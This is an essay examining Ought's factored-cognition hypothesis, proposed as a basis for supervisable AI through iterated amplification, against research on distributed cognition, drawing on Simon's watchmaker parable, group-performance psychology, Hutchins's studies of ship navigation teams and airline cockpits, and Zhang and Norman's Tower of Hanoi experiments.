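# What research on distributed cognition and group problem solving shows about splitting thought into small pieces

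## The claim that thought can be divided, and the ideas needed to test it

Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by breaking it into small, self-contained sub-tasks that separate workers carry out. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that studied the idea as a possible basis for AI systems whose reasoning people could supervise. Dividing up thought is much older than AI. Ship crews, aircrews, laboratories and the volunteers who write Wikipedia all do it, and psychologists and cognitive scientists have studied such groups for decades. Most of these people know a good deal about the whole job and talk to each other while they work, whereas workers under Ought's proposal would have almost none of that knowledge or contact.

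### The hypothesis

*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the organisation Ought, describes the aim of solving difficult problems by composing "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who "don't know the big picture". Context here means everything a worker can see or remember about the whole task while doing one piece of it. Ought introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, a person can look up facts, do sums and weigh a few considerations, but she cannot learn enough physics to answer a question about supersymmetry. She can do much more if she can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who each have their own 15 minutes and work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If every copy can call on 100 further copies, she has 10,100 helpers, and another level brings the number above a million. The question is what, if anything, she still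 could not do as more levels are added.

To make the problem tractable, Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* assumes that all workers are well motivated, have the same background knowledge, and work for about 15 minutes before leaving for good. Such a worker can be treated as a function H that takes a question as text, returns an answer as text, and retains nothing between calls. The problem is then to find a procedure f that takes a task x, makes at most n calls to H, and returns a solution. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that there is one simple f such that, for every task x and every rival method g, some n makes f(x, n) at least as good as g's solution.

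Ought did not consider that a precise statement, since judging which of two solutions to a complex problem is better is itself hard, and since f or g might contain ready-made answers. It asked informally instead whether short and mostly context-free tasks can solve any cognitive problem to arbitrarily high quality, if enough of them are combined in the right way. Ought guessed that they can't. If they could, people could achieve whatever a person achieves through years of learning without any of them learning for more than 15 minutes. Ought kept the question as a target anyway, because it thought that aiming at it might produce methods that make a lot of progress before they reach a limit. A single task that can't be divided would therefore refute only a claim that its proponents already doubted. In a talk to AI researchers, Ought (2018) also asked the more modest question of whether factored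 cognition can match one person working over time on essentially all important tasks. Research on human groups is more useful for answering this second question.

### How a question tree works

In the scheme that Ought described, each question has its own workspace and its own worker, who can write notes, send a reply, or ask sub-questions. Every sub-question opens a new workspace with a different worker, who has the same options, so the questions form a tree. Each workspace has a budget that limits how large its branch can become. The workspaces are isolated from each other, except for what comes in with the question and with the answers to sub-questions. Together with the 15-minute limit, this isolation prevents workers from building up understanding that they don't write down.

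Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a worked example in which the top-level worker receives the question "What is 351 * 5019?". She asks one person for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700. She asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. She then asks a third to add those two numbers and 5019, and she replies with the total, 1,761,669. The person who multiplied by 50 doesn't need to know what the product is for.

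Few interesting questions fit in a line of text. To ask why the hero of a novel crashed his car, you would have to send the novel with the question, and no worker could read it in time. Ought's solution is the pointer, a short reference that people pass around in place of a large object. A worker asked to summarise a book sees only a label, #1. She can open it to see a sentence or so and another label for the rest, or she can pass it on unopened. With pointers and enough workers, the tree can in principle run any computer program, with each person carrying out one step. Ought noted that if the tree fails, the reason must therefore be that people working in short stretches cannot come up with the required program, since the tree could run it.

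Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved dozens of easier exercises and picked up concepts and hunches that she could not easily write down. A stranger given 15 minutes on the next problem has none of them. Splitting the problem among such strangers would require writing down everything the reader has picked up, in pieces they can use. The speaker in the 2018 talk admitted that it was not entirely clear to him how to do this.

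People who work on supervising AI care about the answer because of iterated amplification, a training scheme proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A person answers questions with several copies of an AI system as assistants, and developers train the system to reproduce quickly what this slow team does. The person then works with the improved copies, and the cycle repeats. If the system reproduces the team's work faithfully, each round has the effect of a deeper tree without the expense of staffing one. The idealised limit is HCH (recursively, "humans consulting HCH"), a tree of people with no bound on the number of calls. The appeal is that any bad outcome would have to result from a sequence of small steps that people endorsed. Ought called this far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than training on results alone. Ought also acknowledged that the scheme works only if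 long stretches of problem solving can be broken into short, mostly context-free steps.

### The two watchmakers

The best-known argument that complex things can be divided into pieces predates Ought's by more than fifty years. In *The architecture of complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems tend to consist of sub-systems, which in turn consist of smaller sub-systems. He also argued that complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the parts inside a sub-system affect each other strongly, while the sub-systems affect each other only weakly. One can then study or build each sub-system more or less by itself.

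Simon illustrates this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning with new orders, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces whenever a watchmaker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in a single run. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Hora prospers, while Tempus loses his shop.

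Growney (1981), in *Planning for Interruptions*, calculated the effect of interruptions on each watchmaker. If p is the chance of an interruption while he adds any one part, the chance of adding A parts without a break is (1 − p)^A. With p at 1%, Hora completes a ten-part unit in about 90 of every 100 attempts (0.99^10). Tempus, who must add all 1,000 parts without a break, completes a watch in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts (0.99^1000). He therefore makes about 23,000 starts per watch and loses about 100 parts' worth of work on each, or 2.3 million in all. Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he loses only about 59 parts' worth of work to interruptions. Tempus loses roughly 39,000 times as much. When useful work is included, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

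Growney pointed out that before the parable begins, Hora must have sat down and designed a watch that divides into stable units. In her office example, a vice-president needs three uninterrupted hours to write a tightly argued report but is interrupted every 30 minutes on average. If each interruption sends her back to the beginning, she can expect to waste about 740 hours. If she first finds one uninterrupted hour to organise the report into six half-hour segments, the waste falls to about three and a half hours. This saving depends on an hour in which one person has the whole report in mind. A context-limited worker, who sees a single piece of the task and has little time for it, does not get that hour.

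It is also unclear whether thinking resembles a watch. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers objected that real complex systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, with effects that are hard to predict in any general way. He found Simon's hope that such connections matter less "a little optimistic" and preferred to call complex systems both decomposable and non-decomposable.

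### Efficient, or possible at all

Tempus's method is ruinously slow, but given enough time he finishes a watch as good as Hora's. The parable therefore supports the claim that divided work is efficient. Ought's claim concerns whether divided work can succeed at all, given unlimited workers. Ought wanted to know what people could reach in theory, so it excluded every device that only reduces the number of calls to a worker, such as storing old answers for reuse. It could ignore efficiency because nobody intends to run the enormous trees; a trained model is supposed to approximate their results.

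The same finding can therefore matter a great deal to one claim and hardly at all to the other. Suppose that ten people who divide a job take longer over it than three. This is evidence against efficiency but not against possibility. Suppose instead that thirty people with a page of the problem each never find what one well-informed person finds in an afternoon. This is weak evidence against possibility, since three thousand people or a better way of asking might have succeeded. A success that takes an absurd amount of work is still strong evidence of possibility for that task, though it may not carry over to harder ones. Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* proposed five kinds of test, including questions about a whole book, fact-checking and early exercises from a mathematics textbook, each meant to strain an ability that short-term workers might lack. In Ought's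 view, passing them all would not show that a system could solve everything, because new kinds of failure might appear in very large trees.

### Kinds of task, and what groups lose

Social psychologists have long known that adding people helps with some tasks and hinders others. Many sort tasks by a scheme Ivan Steiner published in 1972, which Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) explain in *Group Performance and Leadership*. A task is divisible if different people can do different parts of it, as when a family cooks a dinner of several dishes, and unitary if everyone has to do the same thing, as when people push a stalled car.

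Steiner also distinguished tasks by how members' efforts combine into a result. In an additive task the efforts add up, so a tug-of-war team of eight should pull twice as hard as a team of four. In a disjunctive task the group must settle on one proposal, like a quiz team handing in a single answer, and it can do no better than adopt its best member's answer. If each member independently has an even chance of knowing the answer, the chance that somebody knows it is 75% for two people and 87.5% for three. With 20 people it is so close to 100% that another person adds almost nothing. In a conjunctive task everyone must succeed. A roped party of climbers moves at the pace of its slowest member, so larger parties tend to be slower. Dividing the work can reduce this effect, because the strong climbers can go ahead and fix ropes for the weak.

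These distinctions supply a standard against which to measure a group. Its potential is what the same people would achieve if they worked independently and somebody combined their results in the best way, and process loss is the gap between that and what the group does achieve. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give an invented case. Individuals pull 100 kg on average and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups beat the individuals, but their potential was 400 kg, so 295 kg went missing. (Groups can also exceed their potential, for instance when company makes people try harder, and psychologists call that a process gain.)

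For thinking tasks, researchers estimate a group's potential with a nominal group, a group in name only because its members work alone. For example, four housemates who want to cut their heating bill might each write down ideas separately, then have one of them merge the lists and remove the duplicates. An experimenter compares the merged list with one that four similar people produce by working together.

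Nominal groups somewhat resemble factored cognition because their members work alone, but each member has the whole question. If these groups do well, this suggests that people need not talk while they think, but not that they can manage without context. The standard for success is also lower than Ought's. On a disjunctive problem, a group with no process loss does as well as its best member, whereas a question tree is supposed to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

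The harm done by isolation depends on interdependence, the degree to which doing one piece of a task well requires knowing how the others turn out. Interdependence is low when friends each bring a dish to a party, since the worst outcome is that they all bring the same kind. If one carpenter makes a door and another makes the frame in a different workshop, interdependence is high unless they have agreed on the measurements beforehand and both keep to them. Many thinking tasks have both independent and interdependent parts. Growney acknowledged that the chapters of some reports are independent enough to write one at a time, but those of her vice-president's report were not until she had reorganised it.

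### Four questions for the evidence

Ship's crews and committees differ from question trees, so a success or failure in one is little evidence about the other until we know how they differ. The differences that matter most are how much of the whole each worker knew, who split the work and when, how the pieces were put back together, and who caught the errors.

Knowledge of the whole comes first because groups that divide their work seldom divide their understanding of it as finely. People who share a goal, a briefing or years of training can volunteer a fact that nobody thought to ask for, while a worker in an isolated workspace can supply only what they are asked for. Ought's imagined workers have some background, since Ought gave H a degree in computer science and allowed for some instruction in advance, but they know nothing about the case at hand beyond what the workspace contains.

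Hora's way of dividing a watch came from somebody who understood watches and had time to think. In a question tree, the worker who receives a question also divides it, within her 15 minutes. Ought proposed spending part of the budget on the division: first ask what approach to take, then ask for the result of taking it, and if necessary ask how to choose an approach. This may work. But where an expert planned the division beforehand, the evidence is about carrying out a good split, and it doesn't show whether people with no view of the whole could have found one.

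Combining the pieces is trivial when they are numbers to add. It is harder when they are conflicting testimonies or sections of an essay, because somebody has to judge whether they fit together. Some problems have a right answer that is obvious once someone says it, which psychologists call a eureka effect. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that without this effect, a group may have the best solution available and still choose another. With real workers, the person who asked the sub-questions must also wait for the answers. Ought considered stopping her clock while she waits, but this gives her extra time to think and so breaks the rule about short contributions. It preferred to bring in a new worker, who continues from the notes in the workspace.

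The watchmakers' arithmetic also gives a reason not to divide thought, because workers make mistakes. Suppose the final answer is right only if 1,000 workers in a tree all answer correctly, each is right 99% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and nobody checks. The chance of a correct final answer is then 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000, the same as Tempus's chance of finishing a watch without interruption. Ought recognized that reliability has to increase as the tree grows, and that a large tree can also go wrong without any visible mistake, when every worker acts sensibly on what she sees but no one sees the whole. It suggested letting later workers reopen and improve earlier answers, and giving workers a pointer to the entire tree so they could inspect it. However, each inspector would have only 15 minutes and see only a small part of the tree at a time, and Ought conceded that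 inspecting the tree might be hard for the same reasons as the original problem.

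## Field observation of ship bridges and airline cockpits

An officer bringing a large ship into harbour needs to know its position every few minutes, and one navigator can't always do the work fast enough, so US Navy ships use a team. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist trained in anthropology, spent years watching such teams and later airline crews. His studies are probably the best-known field evidence on divided thinking. Like workers in a question tree, most members of a navigation team do one small job and pass on a short result, but the senior members have usually done the junior members' jobs.

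Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, recalls going up to a ship's bridge in November 1980, partly for fresh air, after most of a week among the boilers he had come to study. He began the project in earnest in 1984, as a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre, and planned to study how individuals think at work. He realised how much of the thinking was spread across the team only after his first study period at sea. He came to treat the team and its instruments as one system that computes the ship's position. This approach, called distributed cognition, treats a group of people and their tools, rather than the single mind, as the unit that thinks.

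Researchers can directly observe much of the information on a bridge, as spoken numbers, log entries and pencil lines, whereas a psychologist who studies one person's memory has to infer what is in her head. Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that they observed teams on several ships during real operations and took notes throughout. They made long audio recordings aboard two ships, and audio and video recordings aboard another. Hutchins also had many years of experience as a navigator, which must have helped him recognise mistakes.

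### One position fix

Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, summarise the work of a team of up to ten people on a helicopter carrier entering San Diego harbour. The team usually fixed the ship's position every three minutes, each time using three landmarks that also appear on the chart, such as a lighthouse, a tower and the end of a pier.

At an agreed moment, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, point telescopic sights at the landmarks. Each sight has a scale connected to the gyrocompass, which indicates true north. When the lighthouse is in line, the bearing taker reads its direction from the scale as three digits, such as 157, meaning 157 degrees clockwise from north. He says the digits into a telephone. On the bridge, a recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter then sets a protractor-like tool, the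 hoey, to 157 and draws a line on the chart through the lighthouse. The ship must be somewhere on this line. The other two bearings give two more lines, and the ship is in the small triangle where the three cross.

The direction of the lighthouse begins as something a person sees, then becomes a reading on a scale, a spoken number, a written number, an angle on a tool and finally a line. All but the first are external representations, meaning information that people hold outside their heads. Each form suits the next person's job, so the bearing taker doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the lighthouse.

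Some of the tools replace a hard calculation with an easy one. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, gives the example of finding the ship's speed. Navigators could use algebra, but if they take fixes three minutes apart, they can divide the distance travelled in yards by 100 to get the speed in knots. A ship that covers 1,500 yards between fixes is travelling at about 15 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards.

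While the plotter works, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team periodically compares the visual fixes with radar and other sources. The navigator and an assistant supervise, but as Bazerman points out, no one is aware at any moment of everything that is going on. The team's work most closely resembles Ought's proposal in this respect, because people can produce a correct position although most of them attend to only a small part of the problem while they work. However, they may know more than the part they are attending to, and this becomes apparent when someone makes a mistake.

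### Frequent mistakes and few wrong positions

All the teams that Seifert and Hutchins observed did their job satisfactorily. The teams made surprisingly many mistakes, but they caught and corrected virtually all of them internally, so the final positions showed little sign of them. Seifert and Hutchins give no counts, so "virtually all" rests on their judgement as observers. They argue that some error is unavoidable in such work because novices replace experienced people who leave, and novices can learn to work with the others only by doing it.

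A hypothetical calculation shows how much catching mistakes could matter. Suppose a fix depends on six steps, and each goes wrong independently 5% of the time. If nobody notices any mistakes, the fix is right about 74% of the time (0.95^6). If other team members catch and correct 19 of every 20 mistakes, it is right more than 98% of the time, even though the people doing each step are no more careful.

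To catch a mistake, a person must be able to see or hear it, know enough about the work to expect something different, and be paying attention. It also helps if they look at the number differently from the person who produced it. Seifert and Hutchins found that the organisation of the bridge provided all four conditions much of the time.

The chart provides one check. Two lines that aren't parallel cross at a point even if both are wrong, so two bearings would fix the position without showing any error. With three bearings, a mistake in one makes the triangle larger. If the lighthouse is three nautical miles away and somebody turns 157 into 175, the line misses the ship by more than nine-tenths of a nautical mile, which the plotter can hardly overlook. A one-degree error moves the line by only about 100 yards, which the plotter may mistake for ordinary inaccuracy. The plotter also thinks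 of bearings as directions, while the bearing taker may think of them as digits, so the plotter can notice when a number makes no sense.

People who can see and hear each other can also catch each other's mistakes. Members of the team listened to their neighbours and felt responsible for every part of the process they could contribute to. Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for the range of other people's work that a person can perceive. A wide horizon can also be distracting, and Hutchins concluded from his computer simulations of communicating groups that more communication is not always better. Seifert and Hutchins also warn that a heavy workload can cause more mistakes and leave people less attention for noticing them.

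To catch a wrong number, a listener needs some idea of what the right one would look like. The teams benefited from the order in which sailors learn their jobs. Novices start with the simplest tasks, mostly gathering data, and later move on to processing it, so they advance through the jobs in the same order as information moves through the team. A plotter who receives a faulty bearing has therefore taken bearings himself and knows how they go wrong. Such teams don't necessarily have this overlap in knowledge, and Seifert and Hutchins saw no sign that anyone had intended it.

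Some ships also appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations but watches the process and its results. The evaluator can compare the computed position with the world outside, which people busy with calculations may not do. But the evaluator might have prevented some of the mistakes by helping with the work instead, and one who looks only at finished work may find an error much later than a participant would. Ought's suggested inspectors would have a similar role, but without the evaluator's knowledge of the whole job.

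In one case, a more experienced sailor caught a mistake that checking each step separately would not have revealed. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour, a novice had to say how much farther west it could go and still be back by 16:00. He worked out how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked four of these lengths westward from the harbour entrance. The experienced sailor objected that a ship that went as far as the mark could not be back by 16:00. Suppose the ship makes 10 knots and is 10 miles out at noon. The novice's mark is 40 miles out, so the ship would get there at 15:00 and return at 19:00. The right method is to subtract the hour needed to return from the present position and spend half of the remaining three hours going west. The ship should turn back at 13:30, when it is 25 miles out.

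The novice measured correctly but answered a different question from the one he had been given. If he had split the problem and asked a separate worker to mark the point four hours' sailing west of the harbour, that worker would have marked it correctly, but could not have noticed the mistake without knowing what the mark was for. This is the strongest evidence from the ships against isolating workers, because an isolated checker can repeat a calculation but can't easily tell whether it was the right one to do.

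### Reading digits without thinking of direction

Seifert and Hutchins describe the bearing takers as "meter readers", who often reported the numbers on the scale without relating them to the world around the ship. They knew that someone would use the numbers to draw lines on a chart, but had little reason to think about this as they took the readings. They therefore passed on mistakes that they could have recognised. For example, a meter reader would report 018 instead of 180 for a tower plainly to the south, an error that someone thinking about direction would stop to check.

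The failure occurred even though the bearing takers had the relevant context, so giving a worker information about the whole task doesn't ensure that the worker will use it. Seifert and Hutchins suggested changing the instrument. The bearing takers saw only part of the compass scale at a time, and a display of the full circle might remind them which direction each number represents. Seifert and Hutchins called such a display a cognitive artifact, an object made to store, display or transform information for its users.

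Seifert and Hutchins also saw a reason not to do it. A bearing taker who knows roughly what the answer should be may read what he expects to see. If he doesn't know or doesn't care, his reading stays independent of what others believe, which is part of its value as evidence. Designers of question trees face the same choice. A worker who learns why someone wants an answer can notice an absurd one, but may be tempted to supply the answer that fits. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify the trade-off, and their observations don't show which effect is larger.

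### The loss of the gyrocompass

The routine of the bridge depended on instruments designed for it. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes what happened when that routine failed on a large ship entering a harbour. An engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass, so the team could no longer take bearings in the usual way. They searched rather chaotically for a new way to work, and then settled into a stable one.

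With the gyrocompass running, a bearing taker can read true directions from his scale. Without it, he can read only the relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. To turn this into a true bearing, the team must know where the bow is pointing, and for this they had a magnetic compass. A magnetic compass has two errors. Variation is the difference between magnetic and true north in that part of the world, and deviation is the effect of the ship's own magnetism. Navigators count easterly errors as positive and westerly ones as negative. In an example in *Compass Conversions*, a chapter of a navigation manual, a ship is on course 215° true where the variation is 7° west, so its magnetic heading is 222°. Putting the terms together gives:

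true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Suppose a ship's compass heading is 40°, the deviation is 3° and the variation is 14°, and three landmarks have relative bearings of 45°, 130° and 280°. A sailor who works out each bearing from the beginning adds 40 + 3 + 14 + 45 to get 102, 40 + 3 + 14 + 130 to get 187, and 40 + 3 + 14 + 280 to get 337. Each bearing takes three additions, so the fix takes nine. But the first three terms are the same for every landmark. Adding them once takes two additions and gives the ship's true heading, 57°. Adding each relative bearing to 57 takes three more, so the fix takes five in all. With a fix every three minutes, the team would do 100 additions an hour instead of 180.

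The new method also gives a natural division of labour, since one person can work out the true heading while another adds the relative bearings. Hutchins argues that nobody on the bridge designed this arrangement, though an efficiency expert might well have recommended it. Some of the changes came from conscious thought, but the division of the mental work came from team members adapting individually to what they saw as the demands of their own tasks. In his view, the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did, although they may have recognised and learned it afterwards.

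An invented example shows how two sailors can change the way they divide their work without thinking about how to organise the team. One reads out numbers and the other adds them. For the first landmark, the reader gives four numbers. For the next, he notices that the sum of the first three, which is the ship's heading, is already on the paper in front of him, so he reads that out instead because it is quicker. Soon his partner expects two numbers rather than four, and asks for the total if he doesn't get it. By then, one sailor is producing the ship's heading and the other is using it.

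Growney's vice-president had to have the whole report in mind before she could divide it. The sailors' incident suggests that people can sometimes find a good division without such an overview, which is encouraging for Ought's hope that workers could divide questions as they go. However, the sailors repeatedly worked out the same sum with the same partners, and each could adjust to what the other had just done. In a question tree, any such habit would have to be passed on through the workers' notes. The sailors also already had the formula, and discovered a good order for adding its terms.

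The more striking claim, that the organisation found the solution before the sailors realised it, depends on an inference about what they knew. A recording can show that nobody announced a plan, but a sailor may have seen the shortcut and used it without saying so. The arrangement is also vulnerable to an error in the true heading, which turns all three lines by the same angle and can't be found by checking the later additions.

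### Speeds in the cockpit

Hutchins found a similar chain of representations in the cockpit, though manufacturers and airlines had largely planned this one. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* draws on his observations from more than 100 flights and his own training as a pilot. It describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a medium-sized jet, handle the speeds they need for landing. The account is a stylised version of procedures from an airline's manual, which he says crews follow on very nearly every flight.

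An airliner's wings work well at high speed but don't generate enough lift for a slow approach, so pilots enlarge them by extending panels called slats and flaps as they slow down. If the pilots fly too slowly for the current setting, the wings may stall, which is very dangerous near the ground. Extending the panels while flying much too fast puts a heavy load on the panels. Pilots therefore have to make each change close to a particular speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

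Between 25 and 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still has time, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a panel. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds. He opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds, where the speeds for that weight are already printed. The minimum speed is 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with full flaps is 128 knots. He props the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The other pilot repeats them, and each pilot moves four small markers, called speed bugs, to these values on the edge of his own airspeed dial.

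Later, when the cockpit is much busier, neither pilot has to recall the numbers. As the needle falls towards a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever. Instead of solving a difficult aerodynamics problem, the pilots look up a weight and then judge whether a needle is near a marker.

A fifth marker, which pilots call the salmon bug because of its colour, shows the target speed on the final approach. The pilot not flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots. He can check this without subtracting because the base of the salmon bug happens to be about ten knots wide. If the needle points to any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. Pilots found this use for the marker themselves. An engineer who wrote the instrument's specifications for another type of airliner told Hutchins that the specifications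 don't state the marker's width. The drawings show a marker wide enough to find easily and narrow enough not to hide more than one large mark on the scale.

The chain also repeats the same speeds on the card, on two dials, in spoken words and perhaps in both pilots' memories. During the final checklist, each pilot compares his bugs with the other pilot's and with the card. The most likely serious mistake is choosing the wrong card, which would make all the speeds wrong while the two dials still agreed. But the card also shows the weight, and it usually sits a few inches below the panel that displays the actual weight, so either pilot can compare the two at a glance.

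In *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), Edwin Hutchins and Tove Klausen applied the same kind of analysis to recordings of a crew in a flight simulator. They traced a clearance to climb from the controller's radio message to the crew's spoken reply and the new altitude on an instrument. More than one crew member could hear the radio, so a message that one person missed or misheard could still reach the others. As on the ships, an open channel gave people access to information that their formal roles did not require.

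The cockpit is good evidence that people can break a demanding task into steps that need little thought, provided that each step leaves behind exactly what the next one needs. It is weaker evidence that untrained people could carry out the steps. The dial has no labels showing which flap setting belongs between which two bugs, so the pilots have to make that connection themselves. They can do so because each knows how to fly the whole approach. Regulators and airlines had also imposed most of the procedure before the flight, whereas a worker in a question tree would have to invent the speed card as well as use it.

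### Whether the crew and its instruments think

Hutchins wrote that the speed bugs are part of the process by which "the cockpit system remembers speeds", rather than something that helps pilots remember them. With the bugs set, a pilot remembers no more than before, and may well remember less, because he looks at the dial instead of recalling the speeds. Hutchins calls the process memory because the pilots, the card and the dial together store a result and use it later to guide action, which is the function one would normally assign to memory.

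The sociologist Graham Button objected to this computational vocabulary in *Book Review* (1997). He admired the description of navigation in Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* and thought that only someone who could navigate could have written it, but he thought the book's treatment of cognitive science was worse. He argued that the account of what the sailors do would be just as convincing without the talk of computation. Sociologists had been asking for decades how people with different duties manage to act together, and Button did not see what they would gain by calling a social organisation a "computational architecture". He also thought that cognitive science was wrong to treat the mind as a computer, and that Hutchins was extending this mistake from individuals to groups.

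Hutchins, however, makes no special commitment in *Cognition in the Wild* about what kind of computation goes on inside a person. He even suggests that the usual computer model describes a mind poorly and a group working with symbols fairly well. On his account, early cognitive scientists looked at people manipulating written symbols, removed the people, and took what was left for a model of thought. He later called this a category error in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed *Cognition in the Wild*, therefore read it as an attack on the idea that reasoning happens inside individual heads, which is almost the opposite of Button's reading.

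In *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, Halverson (2002) responds to a related complaint, that describing people and instruments in the same terms denies people's humanity. She argues that a common vocabulary does not equate the two. She also quotes Hutchins and his colleagues, who held that a process isn't cognitive simply because it happens in a brain, and that it can still be cognitive if it happens between several brains. But she acknowledges that such studies may owe their success more to careful observation than to the theory, and she doesn't pursue the question. This leaves Button's main point largely unanswered. Much of what is useful in the account of errors can be put in ordinary words such as "overhear" and "check".

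In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a different objection to claims that thinking extends beyond the head. They argued that an object can affect a person's thinking, even constantly and reliably, without being part of it. They also argued that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper have meaning only by convention. By this standard, the number 128 on a speed card aids cognition but is not part of it. Hutchins's definition avoids the objection only by using a different standard, which is whether the whole system stores and transforms information, so observing more cockpits cannot settle the disagreement.

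Whether a group can be said to think matters little for factored cognition. A tree of workers that reliably gave good answers would be useful either way. Hutchins's more important claim is that a group's performance depends on how it is organised and can't be predicted from its members' abilities alone. He could have made that claim without saying that the group thinks.

### What routine work leaves untested

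Navigation near a coast is well suited to being split into small pieces. People developed the charts, instruments and procedures over centuries, so the problem is already divided into pieces that fit together before a sailor takes the first bearing. The team knows what a correct result looks like, and can soon detect a bad one from the depth of the water or the next fix. People studying whether a new medical treatment works, or why an economy stopped growing, may have none of these advantages.

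Latour anticipated the objection that sailors may apply routine knowledge as a group, but discoveries still come from exceptional individual minds. He replied that historians and sociologists of science had found much the same pattern in laboratories, where discoveries depended on whole communities and their instruments. Even if he is right, scientists in a laboratory share years of training and talk to each other every day. Their success would support the claim that groups can think well together, but not that strangers with one page each can.

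The field studies also lack a comparison, such as a count of wrong positions on a similar ship whose team members worked in separate rooms and knew nothing of each other's jobs. Seifert and Hutchins give plausible reasons why overlapping knowledge catches mistakes, but without such a comparison we can't tell how many it catches. The triangle on the chart might catch most of them, and a tree of isolated workers could use a similar check. The observers also saw crews that coped. Hutchins never saw a crew forget to set the approach speeds, but he notes that crews do sometimes miss such items, and that a fatal accident may result.

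## Experiments on instruments, notations and written records as aids to thought

Laboratory experimenters can give people the same problem in different forms and compare the results, whereas an observer on a ship's bridge can't take away the chart to find out how much it helps. Such experiments are useful for judging factored cognition because workers in a question tree depend entirely on what others have written down, so the form of the notes could affect how well they think.

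A person can hold only a little information in mind at once, in what psychologists call working memory. People therefore use objects outside the head to save mental effort, which is called cognitive offloading. Hutchins points out in the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts* that someone with a shopping list uses different skills, writing and reading, to do the same job. The list, like the pilots' speed bugs, does not improve its user's memory.

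*Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) explains a related distinction the psychologist Donald Norman drew between how an aid to thought looks to an observer and how it looks to its user. To an observer, a shopper and her list form a system that can remember more than she can. To the shopper, the list changes the task from recalling 40 items to keeping the list, reading it and marking her place. A group could likewise become more capable while each member does something that requires less understanding.

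### One puzzle with its rules in different places

Zhang and Norman tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move objects of different sizes between three places. They asked 18 students to imagine waiting tables in a strange restaurant. In the example in the instructions, three objects start in the middle place, and the large one must end up on the left, the medium one in the middle and the small one on the right. The puzzle has three rules:

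1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object in a place.

The player may use only one hand and may not put anything on the table. The shortest solution takes seven moves. The large object goes right, the medium one goes left, and the large one joins it. The small object can now go right. Then the large one goes right, the medium one goes to the middle, and the large one goes left.

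In one version, the objects were oranges on plates. A player can pick up any orange from a plate, so the students had to memorise all three rules. Another version used rings on poles. Each ring blocks the ones below it, and a player may move only one at a time, so he can take only the top ring. Rule 2 ensures that the top ring is always the largest on its pole, so the experimenters didn't need to mention rule 3, because a player who keeps the first two rules cannot break it.

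The last version used full cups of coffee, and the experimenters stated only rule 1. A player can't move a cup while another is standing on it, so rule 3 again didn't need to be stated. Putting a small cup on top of a larger one spills the coffee, which discourages the player from breaking rule 2. Zhang and Norman acknowledged that this deterrent depends on knowing that waiters shouldn't spill coffee in front of customers.

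Each student played all three versions in random order, after reciting the stated rules twice without a mistake. Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives the average results for what appears to be the same experiment:

| Objects | Rules to remember | Seconds | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
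| Rings | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee cups | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The students took about 2.4 times as long with oranges as with coffee. They made more moves and spent about 40% longer on each. The differences between rings and coffee could be due to chance. Every error broke a rule that the student had to remember, but this partly reflects the design, since the coffee version left only one such rule to break.

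Zhang and Norman suggested two reasons for the improvement. A player can check a built-in rule by looking, which leaves more working memory for planning. The coffee cups may also have made a good strategy easier to notice. Since a small cup can't go on top of a larger one, it makes sense to put the smallest cup in its final place first. The students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games, but in only 11 of the orange games and 10 of the ring games. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributed to the improvement.

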